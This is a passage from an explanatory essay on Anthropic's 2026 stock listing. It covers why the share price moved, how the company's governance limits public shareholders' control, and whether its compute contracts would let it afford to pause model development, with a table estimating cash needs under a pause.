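The limited supply of shares also mattered. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that the public sale covered only about 8% of Anthropic's outstanding shares, with up to a fifth of those shares set aside for ordinary investors. When many people want a small number of shares, the price can jump even if no one has changed their mind about the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, though he has an interest in promoting OpenAI's own listing.

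The wider market also affected Anthropic's share price. Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the company's first day of trading because investors were worried about AI in general. The following Monday, AI infrastructure shares rose strongly while Anthropic's fell. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) connects that fall to the company's unusual governance and to the supply of shares. The shares later recovered around the time Anthropic joined an index of very large companies, which required funds that copy the index to buy them.

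Anthropic's value changed by roughly $750 billion between the share price's low of about $82 and its record high, counting all 18.1 billion shares. That is more than 80% of its total commitments, and Anthropic announced no comparable change in its contracts during those days. An event that affected only the contracts, such as a canceled deal or a delayed site, would be a better test, though investors might still disagree about whether losing a supplier hurt Anthropic by reducing its capacity or helped it by lowering its costs.

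Anthropic has not yet reported results as a listed company, so its third-quarter figures are still the latest. On 22 November, InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis* found no announced date for the next results and guessed that they would come in late February 2027.

### Could Anthropic still slow down?

Anthropic says it exists to develop advanced AI responsibly, which might one day mean holding back a model it considers dangerous. Some people doubt that it would. The day before trading began, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and protesters gathered outside its headquarters the next day. The compute contracts are another reason for doubt, because a company whose bill will average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030 needs better products to sell, and public shareholders may punish it for delaying one.

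Anthropic's legal structure protects it well against its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Directors of an ordinary company have less room to give up profit for safety. But the duty allows and does not require Anthropic to slow down, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

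Public shareholders can't vote the managers out either. A company owned by Anthropic's seven founders holds one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally chooses a majority of the board.

Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, and that the trust will really run the company only after enough founders have left. He also sees the trustees as good at governance in general, rather than as specialists who would step in over AI safety.

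The contracts constrain Anthropic more than the votes do, but mostly in later years. Suppose Anthropic stopped releasing new models for a year, and its revenue either stayed at the third-quarter pace or fell by half as customers left for rivals. If its other costs stayed at about $18 billion a year, it would have to draw the following amounts from its roughly $264 billion.

| Year of the pause | Revenue flat at $67.8 billion | Revenue halved |
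| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $21 billion | $55 billion |
| An average year from late 2027 to 2030 | $68 billion | $102 billion |

Anthropic could therefore afford a pause in 2027 even if it went badly. The IPO makes this easier because Anthropic already has the money it raised and would keep it if the share price fell. A pause in 2029 would be much harder to afford unless revenue had grown a great deal by then.

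If Anthropic stopped training a new model, it would still owe the rent on its machines, but it could use them to serve more customers or do safety research. Pausing training would cost less at first than withdrawing a model that people already use.

Anthropic doesn't seem to plan on slowing down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it wants limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own AI research. These are arguments about competition, and Anthropic could have made them without public shareholders or long contracts.

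Mowshowitz also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company while selling shares. If so, the IPO affected what Anthropic was willing to promise in public.

The share price could still influence the decision through the staff. Anthropic pays its employees largely in shares, so a long pause that halved the price would cut the value of their pay, and rivals would quickly make them offers. The founders would also need these employees' votes to overrule the trust.
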